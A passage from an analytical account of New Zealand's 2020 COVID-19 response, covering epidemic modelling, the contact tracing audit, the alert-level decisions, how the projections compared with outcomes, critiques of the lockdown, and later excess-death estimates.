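"Contained" means a steady average of fewer than 50 new cases a day. The distinction between containment and an outbreak is slight here, because R at Level 3 is above 1 in every scenario and cases would eventually grow. The estimate of one half comes from only 50 runs, so the true probability could easily be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent.

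On these results, the planned four weeks of lockdown would not eliminate the virus, and even three months might not. But Level 4 had begun only two weeks earlier, so the team had little New Zealand data on it and took its values from other countries. The lowest R it listed for a comparable lockdown abroad was 0.9, in Norway, so its optimistic scenario assumed that New Zealand would do better.

New Zealand did better still, with a best estimate of R at Level 4 of 0.48 by 20 April and a later estimate of 0.35. Elimination within weeks had become realistic, because over 28 days an R of 0.48 reduces the number of new infections per round to less than 2 per cent of its starting level, and an R of 0.35 reduces it to about 0.3 per cent. An R of 0.65 reduces it to about 9 per cent.

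### From intensive care beds to contact tracing

The stochastic model could also forecast the number of hospital patients, but Plank and colleagues left these forecasts out of most of their results. With so few cases, hospitals were in no danger of filling up. The government's main limit was now how many cases public health staff could find and isolate before those people infected others.

Contact tracing capacity, unlike hospital capacity, can slow an epidemic, because tracers who work fast enough lower R. If there are more cases than they can trace in time, R rises and they fall further behind. Extra intensive care beds help patients but do not reduce transmission, so exponential growth soon fills them.

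The Ministry of Health asked Ayesha Verrall, an infectious diseases doctor at the University of Otago, to audit the country's contact tracing. She had co-written the case for elimination that Baker and colleagues published on 3 April. On 9 April she met officials and call-centre staff and telephoned medical officers of health, and she completed her report the next day. It is an appendix to the Office of the Minister of Health's *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Action Plan* (2020).

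Verrall found that the 12 regional public health units were the main obstacle to expanding contact tracing. Many were at or beyond their limit when the lockdown began, although the whole country had only 70 to 86 new cases a day that week. Some had since borrowed staff from vaccination and school programmes, but those staff would have to go back to their usual work.

The ministry had set up a national call centre on 24 March to trace some contacts. Verrall called it impressive for a service only weeks old, but between 2 and 8 April its staff took an average of 2.3 days after receiving a referral to tell the contact to isolate. They could easily reach only 60 per cent of contacts by phone, partly because people ignored calls from unknown numbers. Nobody could measure the whole process, from a person's first symptoms to the quarantine of their contacts.

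A rough calculation shows why those delays mattered. Suppose someone falls ill, infects a friend that day and isolates 2.2 days later, and their contacts are referred to the call centre immediately. If the call centre takes another 2.3 days to reach the friend, 4.5 days have passed since the friend was infected. People pass on the virus an average of five days after catching it, so little time is left to prevent the next infections. Cutting the call centre's delay to one day would leave much more.

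Verrall made eight recommendations. She advised the public health units to expand their capacity three- to four-fold for as long as covid-19 remained a threat, and the ministry to plan for up to 1,000 new cases a day and finish its smartphone app. She also recommended daily contact with people in home quarantine. She proposed 17 performance measures, three of them critical. One target was to isolate 80 per cent of an infected person's close contacts within 24 hours of the positive test result.

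She chose 1,000 a day because large outbreaks can grow very fast. In South Korea, an outbreak at a church had passed 4,000 cases in less than three weeks. By late April New Zealand's public health units could handle 185 cases a day. If cases doubled every three days, they would go from 185 to 1,000 in about a week.

Verrall's strongest claim was that rapid case detection and contact tracing, combined with other basic public health measures, could reduce the spread of covid-19 by more than 90 per cent, making them as effective as many vaccines. A 90 per cent reduction would bring an R of 2.5 down to 0.25, lower than any estimate of R under Level 4. If that were achievable, the country would hardly have needed a lockdown. She also wrote that there was no evidence yet of transmission by people without symptoms, although the ministry's strategy team had estimated that about 12 per cent of cases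 caught the virus from people who had not yet developed symptoms.

The ministry accepted the recommendations and asked Cabinet for $55 million. However, the target for tracing contacts changed from 24 hours in Verrall's audit to three days from notification of a case in the Cabinet paper of 20 April, then to two days in the paper of 11 May. Verrall may have agreed to some of the changes, since she wrote to Bloomfield about revised indicators on 2 May, according to the Ministry of Health (2020). Between 13 April and 4 May, tracers reached 86 per cent of contacts within two days, but they had very few cases to follow up.

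Ministers appointed a committee on 6 May to check the ministry's progress. The Contact Tracing Assurance Committee (2020) reported in July, and the Ministry of Health (2020) said in August that the report confirmed the ministry had met Verrall's recommendations.

### The criteria for easing

On 14 April Cabinet noted the factors it would consider before leaving Level 4. Bloomfield had to be satisfied on four of them, the last of which included intensive care capacity, the health workforce and protective equipment. Ministers would also take into account the economy and society, public attitudes and whether officials could put new rules into practice.

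The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Review of COVID-19 Alert Level 4*, which contains Ardern's paper for the 20 April decision, gives the evidence on each.

| Condition | Evidence by 20 April |
|---|---|
| Undetected community transmission is unlikely | 74,401 tests in all; all eight cases reported on 17 April had links to known cases or clusters |
| Enough testing and contact tracing | Laboratories could do 6,539 tests a day; tracers could make about 5,000 calls a day |
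| Strong border and isolation measures | 1,078 people in quarantine or managed isolation |
| Enough capacity in the health system | Public hospitals were using 50 to 60% of their beds; few patients needed intensive care |
| Effects on the economy and society | Level 4 had cut economic activity by about 40% |
| Public support | Road traffic was about 80% lower than before lockdown |
| Practical readiness | The government had published detailed rules for Level 3 |

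Ardern gave no count of intensive care beds. In March, officials had feared that hospitals would overflow. Now a large share of hospital beds stood empty, and hospitals had cancelled or postponed about 7,300 operations and more than 70,000 appointments for other patients. Bloomfield was satisfied with capacity but increasingly concerned about people with other illnesses.

Hospitals still mattered because a hidden outbreak would eventually appear there. In the paper for 14 April, released by the Office of the Prime Minister, Ardern said the crucial question was how many cases had been missed, because those cases would later arrive as "a bow wave in our hospitals".

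She did not set numerical thresholds, writing that every decision would need judgement under uncertainty. Plank and colleagues had suggested possible rules, such as leaving Level 4 only after a period with no new cases. New Zealand had eight new cases on 17 April, so it would not yet have met that rule.

Officials had also used targeted testing to look for hidden infections. By 20 April they had 1,000 results from Queenstown, Waikato and Canterbury, all negative. If those people had been a random sample, the true rate of infection would very probably have been below 0.3 per cent, which would still allow up to 3,000 infections per million people. The negative tests were reassuring mainly because few patients were turning up in hospital and almost all new cases had a known source.

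Cabinet considered easing the rules by region because eight health districts had recorded 20 cases or fewer. The NZ Herald reported that officials had prepared a plan with 16 regions and at least 84 roadblocks. Ardern preferred a national approach for the sake of public unity and because the plan was not ready.

### Five extra days at Level 4

On 20 April, Cabinet could choose to move to Level 3 when the four weeks ended on 22 April, or wait until 27 April or 6 May. Bloomfield recommended 27 April, after the Anzac Day holiday weekend, and ministers agreed. The delay would allow time for more test results, discourage holiday travel and give schools and businesses time to prepare. According to RNZ's *Covid-19 contact tracing too slow, must be expanded*, Cabinet also considered Verrall's audit in its decision.

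Modelling had a visible but limited part in the paper. Ardern included a chart from Hendy's team showing two possible courses for Level 3, with cases continuing to fall if R was 0.94 and beginning to rise if it was 1.22. With five days between rounds of infection, 100 new cases per round would become about 48 after two months at the lower value and nearly 1,100 at the higher one. Another chart showed that two more weeks of lockdown would delay a resurgence if Level 3 was too weak. Neither chart gave a probability of elimination, and nobody knew which value of R was right. Ardern wrote that the only way to find out was to move cautiously to Level 3 and check after two weeks.

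She was more definite about the costs of lockdown. The Treasury estimated that each extra month at Level 4 reduced annual GDP by 3 per cent, and each month at Level 3 by 2 per cent. Forecasters expected GDP to shrink by 15 per cent by the end of June and unemployment to reach 9 per cent. The paper also acknowledged that the restrictions at Levels 3 and 4 interfered with New Zealanders' human rights more seriously and more widely than anything in living memory. Officials had written in the paper proposing the lockdown, four weeks earlier, that there were no human rights implications.

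Ardern argued for accepting these costs on the grounds that every alternative had costs too. In the 14 April paper, officials estimated that one month at Level 4 followed by a long period at Level 2 would reduce GDP by about 10 per cent over the year, and that a combined 12 months at Levels 3 and 4 would more than triple the fall. Elimination could therefore save money if it prevented repeated lockdowns, but the papers give no estimate of how likely that was. The NZ Herald later reported that neither the Treasury nor the business ministry had done a cost-benefit analysis of covid-19 policy.

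On 2 May, the New Zealand Productivity Commission's *A cost benefit analysis of 5 extra days* (2020) compared the costs and benefits of extending the lockdown by five days. Its author wanted to demonstrate a method, not to criticise the government. According to the NZ Herald, the commission estimated that the extension had most likely saved two lives, and at most 30. It valued each year of life in good health at $33,000 and put the net cost of the five days at $741 million. On those figures, the extension would have had to save roughly 3,000 lives to break even.

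The estimate of the economic loss is plausible. The Treasury later put the cost of two weeks at Level 3 instead of Level 2 at $1.4 billion. Scaling that figure to the difference between Levels 4 and 3 gives about $680 million for five ordinary days, and somewhat less for a holiday weekend.

The estimate of the benefit is more doubtful. Steyn, Plank and colleagues objected in *A critical error in a report on lockdown timing* that the commission had fundamentally misunderstood how disease spreads. A commentary in the Herald also objected to valuing lives as if the whole economy were the budget for buying medicines.

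The small example above shows how a five-day extension could have benefits far beyond the infections it prevented directly. Five days is about one round of infection, so at an R of 0.48 the extension would roughly halve the number of chains left at the start of Level 3. If R then rose to 1.2, the chance that all the chains would die out would be 22 per cent with four chains left and 47 per cent with two. On the Treasury's figures, another month at Level 4 instead of Level 2 would cost about $7.4 billion. The extension would therefore pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a month by about nine percentage points, but nobody had calculated whether it would.

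Later work gives some support to strict, short lockdowns. Researchers at COVID-19 Modelling Aotearoa compared the cost of reaching the same probability of elimination at Levels 3 and 4. Level 4 did not have to last as long, so it was cheaper under optimistic assumptions and cost about the same under pessimistic ones. The researchers did not include longer-term economic costs.

### The move to Level 2

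By the time Cabinet met on 11 May, the country had fewer than five new cases a day, and every case confirmed since 2 April had a known source. But the country had been at Level 3 for only two weeks, about as long as infections take to show up in the case numbers. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Review of COVID-19 Alert Level 3* gives no estimate of R at Level 3 because officials thought it was too early to make one.

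Ardern again cited Hendy's team, whose unfinished modelling suggested that New Zealand could contain the virus at Level 2 if testing, tracing and isolation worked fast enough. She warned that the tracing system had not yet handled a large number of cases.

Bloomfield was most worried about gatherings where strangers mingled and organisers could not control who came. He recommended keeping bars and clubs closed for up to four weeks, with a review after two. Cabinet moved the country to Level 2 at 11.59 pm on 13 May, but limited social gatherings to ten people and kept bars closed until 21 May.

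The paper also set a new test for going back to Level 3, which the government would do if local transmission returned on a scale that was hard to contain with the detection, tracing and isolation systems. A single case of community transmission would not necessarily be enough. Hospital capacity was not part of the test, but Bloomfield still had to confirm that it was sufficient before the country eased its rules.

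### How long without a case?

Level 1 would remove limits on gatherings and physical distancing rules, so ministers needed to be confident that no chains of infection remained. Days without a new case were the obvious evidence, but the strength of that evidence depended on what proportion of infections testing would find.

Wilson, Parry and colleagues (2020) addressed this question in *When Can Elimination of SARS-CoV-2 Infection be Assumed?*, using a stochastic version of CovidSIM. They started with ten infected people, assumed no more arrived from abroad and ran 10,000 simulations for each set of inputs. In their main scenario, 39.5 per cent of people with symptoms saw a doctor, who tested 95 per cent of them. That meant about 7,800 tests per million people a week, slightly fewer than New Zealand was doing.

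| Testing of people with symptoms | Days without a case for a 50% chance of elimination | Days for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 39.5% see a doctor, 95% of those have a test | 12 to 15 | 27 to 33 |
| 30% see a doctor, 60% of those have a test | 17 to 24 | 38 to 51 |
| 20% see a doctor, 30% of those have a test | 24 to 42 | 53 to 91 |

The lower figure in each range is for an R of 0.5 and the higher for an R of 1. Even with the best testing, doctors find just under 30 per cent of infections, because some people have no symptoms, many never see a doctor and the test misses some cases. A hidden chain would then have to reach about nine infections for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With the least testing, doctors find only about 5 per cent, and the chain would have to reach nearly 60. Starting with 1,000 infected people instead of ten made almost no difference, since long gaps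 between cases occur only when few infections are left.

The Te Pūnaha Matatini team's estimates were shorter. In *Probability of elimination for COVID-19 in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Binny, Hendy and colleagues (2020) defined elimination as having no active cases that could lead to further community transmission, not counting people in managed isolation. Using real case data up to 28 May, they estimated that elimination was 95 per cent likely after ten days without a new case if testing detected 75 per cent of people with symptoms, and after 22 days if it detected only 20 per cent.

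The strength of Levels 2 and 3 had little effect on these results. Raising the average time between infections from five days to eight, however, increased the wait for 95 per cent from 12 days to 22. Slower transmission in CovidSIM may therefore explain part of the gap between the two teams' estimates.

Just before Cabinet met to consider Level 1, Hendy told the NZ Herald there was a 95 per cent probability that New Zealand had eliminated the virus, even on pessimistic assumptions about testing. On 8 June, after 17 days without a new case, the government declared community transmission eliminated and moved the country to Level 1.

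That was well short of the 27 to 33 days in the Otago team's model, which would have put the probability between 50 and 95 per cent. There had also been no case without a known source since early April, evidence that neither calculation fully used. Binny, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control*, later agreed that New Zealand had eliminated community transmission in June. But if testing had missed even one active chain of transmission, that chain would have had a nearly 90 per cent chance of growing into a new outbreak once R returned to about 2.5.

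## How the projections compared with what happened

When New Zealand moved to Level 1 on 8 June 2020, covid-19 had killed 22 people there. In March the Otago team had given a main range of 8,560 to 14,400 deaths, and Te Pūnaha Matatini had estimated more than 80,000 in an uncontrolled epidemic. Supporters of the lockdown took the gap as a measure of the lives it had saved, while critics took it as a sign that the models were wrong.

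### The first wave

Jefferies, French and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 in New Zealand and the impact of the national response*, described every confirmed and probable case up to 13 May, using the national disease database and the results of all 212,001 tests. They estimated when people caught the virus by counting back one incubation period from their first symptoms, then compared five phases of the response.

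| Phase | Cases caught in New Zealand per day | Share of cases found by contact tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February to 15 March: first travel restrictions | 4.6 | 30% |
| 16 to 25 March: border closure, Levels 2 and 3 | 42.2 | 37% |
| 26 March to 10 April: first half of Level 4 | 16.0 | 66% |
| 11 to 27 April: second half of Level 4 | 2.6 | 87% |
| 28 April to 13 May: Level 3 | 0.4 | 73% |

Of the 1,503 people in the study, 95 went to hospital and ten to intensive care. The 22 who died had an average age of 81.5, and 16 of them lived in aged care homes. More than two thirds of all cases were travellers or people linked to them.

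The study has no comparison group, and the government raised the alert level so quickly that Jefferies and colleagues could not separate the effects of the different levels. People also began isolating much sooner during the same weeks. In the first phase they isolated an average of 7.2 days after falling ill, but by the second half of Level 4 they isolated an average of 2.7 days before falling ill, because tracers had already found them as contacts. Some of the fall in infections therefore came from tracing and quarantine rather than from keeping everyone else at home.

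From 1 May, New Zealand went 102 days without recorded local transmission before a new outbreak appeared in Auckland on 11 August. The last case connected with the first wave came on 22 May, after that count began, and *Model-free estimation of COVID-19 transmission dynamics from a complete outbreak* reports no community cases from then until 10 August.

The Otago team had warned that Māori and Pacific peoples would probably suffer more than others. Māori made up about 16 per cent of the population but only 9 per cent of cases, mainly because the virus did not spread far beyond travellers and their contacts. However, Pacific peoples caught it locally at about twice the rate of Europeans.

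### What a low death toll can test

The March projections were conditional. The Otago report of 23 March described what might happen if the attempt to eradicate the virus failed, but the attempt succeeded. The total of 22 deaths therefore doesn't show whether the model would have been right about an uncontrolled epidemic or wrong by a factor of ten.

Gibson (2020), in *Government Mandated Lockdowns Do Not Reduce Covid-19 Deaths*, objected that defenders of the models could always explain a forecast that was too high by pointing to the measures governments took afterwards. He compared this with the philosopher Karl Popper's description of unscientific theories that could explain whatever happened. Gibson thought Sweden offered a real test because it did not change its strategy. In mid-April, researchers using the Imperial College approach forecast 80,000 Swedish deaths by mid-May, but about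 3,500 people died.

The Swedish forecast was badly wrong, but the error does not show which part of the model was at fault. Swedes may have reduced their contacts more than the researchers assumed, or the researchers may have set the death rate or the infectiousness of the virus too high. For New Zealand, each of these assumptions can be checked separately.

### The inputs in hindsight

The first wave gives rough figures for severe illness, but they depend on how many infections testing missed. In their later model of the outbreak, Binny and colleagues assumed that about one in every two infections was reported. The table shows the March inputs as shares of everyone infected.

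| | Needed hospital | Needed intensive care | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otago, 16 March | 2.8% | 0.44% | 0.25% |
| Otago, 23 March | 0.67% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| Otago worst case, 24 March | 2.9% | 0.74% | 0.56% |
| Te Pūnaha Matatini, 25 March | 5% | 1.25% | 1%, or 2% beyond ICU capacity |
| First wave, if testing found every infection | 6.3% | 0.67% | 1.5% |
| First wave, if testing found half | 3.2% | 0.33% | 0.73% |

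The Otago hospital figure of 23 March, which the researchers had called highly uncertain, was almost certainly too low. It fits the first wave only if testing missed more than eight infections for each one it found. That would mean about 14,000 infections, and an outbreak that large is very unlikely to have died out unnoticed by June. Doctors' decisions about whom to admit may explain part of the difference. The Otago team had expected people with milder pneumonia to stay at home during a large epidemic, but in April 2020 the hospitals were half empty and could admit them.

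Te Pūnaha Matatini's figure for intensive care looks too high, by a factor of nearly four if testing found half of infections. This is a loose estimate because it is based on only ten patients. Jefferies and colleagues put the share of reported cases who needed intensive care between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent.

Twice as many people died as entered intensive care. The Otago scenario with the most deaths had projected 14,400 deaths and 8,000 ICU patients, a similar ratio that had looked odd in March. Elderly people in care homes often died without going to an ICU.

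Binny and colleagues combined age-specific death rates from international studies with New Zealand's age structure and estimated that 0.88 per cent of everyone infected would die. That is close to Te Pūnaha Matatini's basic rate of 1 per cent and almost three times the Otago rate. Applied to the Otago scenario with an R0 of 2.5 and 25 per cent fewer contacts, it would give about 37,000 deaths instead of 12,700. The first wave's death rate, 0.73 per cent if testing found half of infections, is compatible with this estimate, but it depends heavily on a few care homes and would be 0.2 per cent without the 16 residents who died.

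The assumed reproduction number proved more accurate. Both modelling teams had treated 2.5 as the most plausible R0. Binny and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.4 for the weeks before the Auckland outbreak of August 2020 was discovered, when people were living almost normally at Level 1. The estimate for March 2020, before Level 4, is 1.8. People were already nervous, some were keeping apart, and the country spent two days each at Levels 2 and 3. This estimate is 25 per cent lower than 2.4, the same percentage as the "modest" contact reduction in the Otago scenarios.

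With an Rc of 1.8 and five days between rounds of infection, cases double about every six days. The Cabinet paper of 23 March had given a doubling time of five days, a good estimate for conditions that month.

The modellers' largest error was to underestimate how much the lockdown would reduce transmission. Te Pūnaha Matatini's strictest modelled package of controls lowered Rc to 0.75, and the Otago team's stronger option, a 50 per cent cut in contacts, left it at 1.25. Level 4 actually lowered it to about 0.35. Reducing 100 new cases per round of infection to ten takes about eight rounds at an Rc of 0.75, but little more than two at 0.35.

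The bed counts were optimistic. The Otago report had allowed for 221 ICU beds and Te Pūnaha Matatini's for 500, but even in October 2021 hospitals had normal staffing for only about 186. In an epidemic that doubles every five days, 186 beds would fill about a week sooner than 500, and little more than a day sooner than 221.

Even with better inputs, a model would have shown mitigation exceeding intensive care capacity. If Rc had stayed at 1.8 because people were cautious, with no lockdown, about 12 per cent of the population would have carried the virus at the peak in the simplest SEIR model. If 0.33 per cent of those infected at any time needed intensive care, nearly 2,000 people would have needed an ICU bed at that point. That is ten times the number of staffed beds, and more than three times the 563 spaces in the March survey.

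### An earlier or later lockdown

Binny and colleagues used a stochastic model to estimate what would have happened if the government had acted on different dates. They started each simulation with the real infected travellers and their actual dates of arrival and illness. The group included Michael Baker and several of the government's modelling advisers, so the study is not an independent review.

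The two values of Rc came from an earlier analysis by much of the same team. The researchers ran the model with many values, compared the average number of new cases it produced for each day with the actual number from 10 March to 27 April, and kept the values that fitted best. They compared the square roots of the daily numbers so that the few days with the most cases would not dominate the result. The best fit was 1.8 before Level 4 (range 1.44 to 1.94) and 0.35 during it (range 0.28 to 0.44).

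With the actual dates, 5,000 simulations averaged 1,448 reported cases and 23 deaths by the end of Level 3, compared with 1,503 and 22 in reality. The cases match partly because the team had chosen the values of Rc to fit them. Deaths are a fairer test because the death rate came from other countries, though most individual simulations gave between 14 and 33 deaths.

The other scenarios change only the starting date and keep the actual lengths of Level 4 (33 days) and Level 3 (16 days).

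| Start of Level 4 | Most new cases in a day | Reported cases by the end of Level 3 | Deaths by then | Chance of elimination five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 69 | 953 | 14 | 63% |
| 25 March (actual date) | 80 | 1,448 | 23 | 66% |
| 30 March | 108 | 2,373 | 39 | 57% |
| 4 April | 179 | 3,988 | 67 | 38% |
| 14 April | 503 | 11,534 | 200 | 7% |

Each five-day delay multiplies the number of cases by about 1.7. The earliest start gives a slightly lower chance of elimination only because of one traveller in the data, who arrived before 25 March but fell ill near the end of Level 4. If the lockdown had started and finished five days earlier, that person would have been most infectious under the looser rules of Level 3.

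Even with the actual dates, about a third of the simulations had not reached elimination five weeks after Level 3 ended, so New Zealand was somewhat lucky to reach zero when it did. The team had no reliable estimate of Rc at Level 3 and assumed 0.95. A value of 0.7 would raise the chance of elimination from 66 to about 80 per cent, and a value of 1.1 would lower it to about 59 per cent.

The timing of the border measures mattered less than the timing of the lockdown. Introducing the self-isolation requirement for travellers five days earlier would have made almost no difference, because it would have affected only 33 more infected people and the team assumed that isolating at home prevented about a third of transmission. Closing the border five days later would have added 10 per cent to the number of cases, compared with 64 per cent for a five-day delay to Level 4.

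In the scenario with the longest delay, three weeks, New Zealand would have had 11,534 cases. If the same share of reported cases had needed intensive care as in the real first wave, there would have been about 77 ICU patients, spread over several weeks, and hospitals could have treated them. But more than 500 new cases a day would have far exceeded the capacity of the contact tracers, who could handle about 100 a day in early April. The chance of elimination would have been small even though the ICUs were far from full.

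Binny and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with the border measures but without Levels 3 and 4. It peaked in mid-June, with 47,592 reported cases in a day, and killed 31,905 people. That death toll is well under half of Te Pūnaha Matatini's March estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic. For this simulation, the team used a lower reproduction number and did not raise the death rate when hospitals were full.

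The projection is probably too high in one respect, because it keeps Rc at 1.8 throughout, even while hundreds of people are dying every day. People would have stayed at home more as deaths rose, and the government would very likely have intervened.

### Gibson's case against the lockdown

Gibson argued that if people protect themselves when they see danger, an order to stay at home adds cost but little protection. He looked for evidence in the United States, where about 77 per cent of 3,109 counties were under lockdown in early April and the rest had only social distancing rules. After adjusting for 22 other characteristics, including population density, income and the share of people in nursing homes, he found no significant difference in deaths between the two groups.

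Governors might have locked down the places where they expected the worst epidemics, which would hide any benefit. Gibson tried to correct for this by using political factors to predict which counties would have a lockdown. Counties without one were all in states with Republican governors, so he used the governor's party, any upcoming election for governor and recent shifts in voting. He again found no significant effect.

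Hendy, Wiles and colleagues (2022), in *Comment on ‘Government mandated lockdowns do not reduce COVID-19 deaths’*, argued that Gibson had not allowed for the virus spreading from well-connected cities to isolated rural counties. They also objected that he had compared counties on arbitrary dates while the epidemic was still moving between them. They said political affiliation could not serve as a neutral predictor of lockdown, because it follows the same divide between city and country and could affect deaths in other ways. Gibson (2022) defended his analysis in the same issue of the journal, in *Rebuttal of Hendy, Wiles, Binny and Plank*.

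The objection about dates is particularly strong for 23 March, the first date Gibson tested. He accepted that a death typically comes about three weeks after infection, so people who had died by then had mostly been infected by 2 March. The first American stay-at-home orders came in mid-March, too late to reduce deaths by 23 March however well lockdowns worked, so the data could not have guided Cabinet's decision.

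By 11 May there had been enough time for an effect to show, but Gibson's estimates were too imprecise to establish that lockdowns were ineffective. His standard errors are consistent with anything from about a quarter fewer deaths in lockdown counties to a third more. With the political correction, the range is from about three quarters fewer to three times as many. American counties also could not close their borders, so they are a poor guide to what a lockdown can do on an island trying to eliminate the virus.

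Gibson's estimate of the economic cost is more useful. Using the Treasury's assumptions that Level 4 reduced output by 40 per cent, Level 3 by 25 and Level 2 by 10 to 15, he calculated that New Zealand lost at least $10 billion, or 3.3 per cent of annual GDP, compared with staying at Level 2. This assumes that output at Level 2 would not have fallen further as an epidemic spread. He also wrote that the government had gone against advice to stay at Level 2 for 30 days. Officials did give that advice on 20 March, but three days later they recommended Level 3 and called Level 4 inevitable.

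He later compared countries in *Hard, not early* (Gibson, 2022), using the timing of deaths in each OECD country to estimate when infections had peaked. He concluded that New Zealand's infections had peaked before the strictest rules began, and that the country would have had only 310 more deaths with Sweden's restrictions.

Infections may have started to fall a few days before Level 4. Jefferies and colleagues found the highest rate in the ten days before it, but that period was too long to show when the fall began. Binny and colleagues could not date the fall either, because they assumed one value of Rc up to 25 March and another afterwards. But 22 deaths, most in care homes, are very weak evidence for the date of a national peak. Elimination also required cases to keep falling quickly for weeks after the peak, and a country with milder rules might have had a long tail of infections, any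 of which could have restarted the epidemic.

The cost-benefit argument depends on how many people would have died without the lockdown. A cost of $10 billion works out at about $32 million for each death avoided if that number is 310, and about $310,000 if it is Binny and colleagues' 31,900. The New Zealand Initiative's *Covid-19 costs and benefits* gives illustrative thresholds: permanently avoiding 12,600 deaths might justify giving up 3.7 per cent of one year's GDP, and avoiding 33,600 might justify 6.1 per cent. The lockdown easily meets this test with the higher estimate of deaths but falls far short with the lower one. The think tank's economist noted that GDP could have fallen a lot anyway, and that a single lockdown is not a permanent solution.

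### Plan B

Plan B, a group of academics, doctors and others, wanted the country to go back to flattening the curve. In *Chasing elimination through lockdowns is stamping out livelihoods and lives* (Sundborn, Thornley and colleagues, 2020), they proposed slowing transmission, keeping hospitals and intensive care within capacity, and concentrating on protecting frail and elderly people.

Their main objection was that elimination had no end. They wrote that, by the usual criteria for diseases such as measles, it would require 36 months without community transmission, and that any breach of the border could bring another lockdown. The estimated losses from a recent 16-day lockdown in Auckland were 4,000 to 8,000 jobs and $3 billion to $5 billion. They thought a safe and effective vaccine was at best four years away and more likely a decade or more.

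That forecast proved wrong before the letter appeared. In an addendum dated 9 December, the group acknowledged that Britain had approved a vaccine after about a year. They now argued that the vaccine might be unsafe because it had been rushed, and that nobody knew whether vaccination would allow the border to reopen. Their original objection would have been much stronger if the vaccine had taken four years, because New Zealand would have had to keep its border closed for those four years.

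Plan B also claimed that the lockdown would take 330 times as many years of life as following Sweden's approach. The group took this from an argument by Jay Bhattacharya, a professor of medicine at Stanford. The argument was that average incomes had fallen by $4,500, to about their 2012 level, and that life expectancy had risen by a year since then. If 4.8 million people each lost that year, the total would be 4.8 million years of life, compared with 14,500 lost to covid-19 under Sweden's approach.

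The calculation treats a temporary fall in income as if it permanently undid eight years of progress in medicine, housing and road safety for everyone. In the Ministry of Health's reply, *Response to letter from Sundborn et al*, Town (2020) called the loss of life expectancy implausible because most of the fall in income would be temporary. A Treasury index of economic activity was almost 21 per cent lower in April than a year earlier, but it had recovered by June and was at or slightly above the previous year's level in October.

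Town also thought Plan B had chosen the wrong comparison. The group counted the collapse of tourism as a cost of elimination, but tourism had collapsed worldwide. He thought the fair comparison was with a New Zealand that had the virus, where people would have avoided shops and restaurants out of fear and the government might have imposed repeated restrictions. He conceded that it was too early to estimate the economic effects definitively, and that lockdowns should be a last resort.

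According to the March modelling, flattening the curve would have required some of the lockdowns that Plan B wanted to avoid, unless people voluntarily kept apart to a similar degree. Neither side discussed the proposal's practical weakness in this exchange.

### The cost of emptying the hospitals

The response delayed treatment for some patients who did not have covid-19. By 20 April, hospitals had put off about 7,300 operations, or about 77 for each of the 95 people who went to hospital with covid-19 in the whole first wave.

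The projections contributed directly to this. A hospital that expects to run out of beds has to clear its wards in advance, and in late March nobody could know that Level 4 would work as well as it did. By mid-April, cases were falling and a handful of patients were in intensive care, so there was much less reason to keep beds empty.

In March 2021, Cumming still listed delayed health care among the country's main challenges for the year. Gibson's $10 billion figure covers lost output but not the harm to people's health from waiting for care. A postponed hip replacement means months of pain but barely affects national income, and a late cancer diagnosis may not show up in death statistics for years. An uncontrolled epidemic would have delayed the same care, probably for longer, so a fair assessment of the lockdown would count only the difference between the two delays, which nobody seems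 to have estimated.

### Excess deaths

*Counting the true toll of the Covid-19 pandemic in New Zealand* (Plank, 2025) explains that the toll depends on more than reported covid-19 deaths. That count leaves out people who died because they could not get other medical care, and it does not account for people who survived but would have died of influenza in a normal year. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the difference between all deaths and the number they would have expected without a pandemic.

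In the first year of the pandemic, fewer New Zealanders died than expected. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries and US states before mass vaccination, puts deaths in New Zealand, Australia and Iceland 3 to 6 per cent below expected over 52 weeks. At New Zealand's normal rate of about 600 deaths a week, that is roughly 900 to 1,900 fewer deaths. The closed border and the lockdown probably prevented many deaths from influenza. In 2017, an influenza outbreak helped push total deaths more than 2,200 above the previous year's.

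The same comparison partly supports the critics. Norway and South Korea had no detectable change in deaths, and Denmark and Finland had increases of only 2 to 5 per cent, equivalent to about 600 to 1,600 deaths in New Zealand, far below any of the uncontrolled scenarios. But England and Wales, Italy and Spain had increases of 15 to 20 per cent, equivalent to 4,700 to 6,200 deaths in New Zealand, although all three had imposed lockdowns. Without Level 4, New Zealand might have ended up anywhere in this range, or above it.

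Gibson doubted that the early gains would last, arguing in a poster based on weekly deaths, *Lockdowns only slightly postponed deaths in New Zealand*, that people had mostly died a little later. He also challenged the way others estimated excess deaths. Population growth slowed sharply when the border closed, so researchers who assumed it had continued would expect too many deaths and underestimate the excess.

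Hood (2025) answered in *Cumulative excess deaths in New Zealand in the COVID-19 era* that the standard remedy was to use age-adjusted death rates. Age matters because migrants are mostly young adults, who rarely die, so losing them reduces the population much more than it reduces the expected number of deaths. Gibson (2025) published a reply under the same title.

Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, accepted Gibson's point about the baseline and made a new estimate for 2020 to 2023. They found 1,040 excess deaths, or 0.7 per cent more than expected, with a range that included zero, from 1,134 fewer to 2,927 more. In December 2025 they raised the figure to 2,849, or 2 per cent, with a range of 705 to 4,712, which excludes zero.

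The revision weakens the claim that New Zealand had no extra deaths over the whole pandemic, but it gives little support to the idea that the lockdown only postponed them. The virus had spread through the country by the end of 2023, so the total should include most of the postponed deaths. Even the top of the new range, 4,712, is about a third of the Otago team's 14,400. Vaccines account for much of that difference, since most New Zealanders had been vaccinated before they first caught the virus. In the original estimate, deaths were below the expected level in 2020 and 2021, and all of the excess came in 2022 and 2023.

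## 2021 to 2026: the end of elimination and the official inquiries

New Zealand ended two more outbreaks after June 2020 and kept to elimination until late 2021. It then returned to the aim of keeping an epidemic within hospital capacity, which ministers had rejected in March 2020, but by then most people had been vaccinated. The Auditor-General and a royal commission later examined how the government had planned and what evidence ministers had.

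### Delta and the end of elimination

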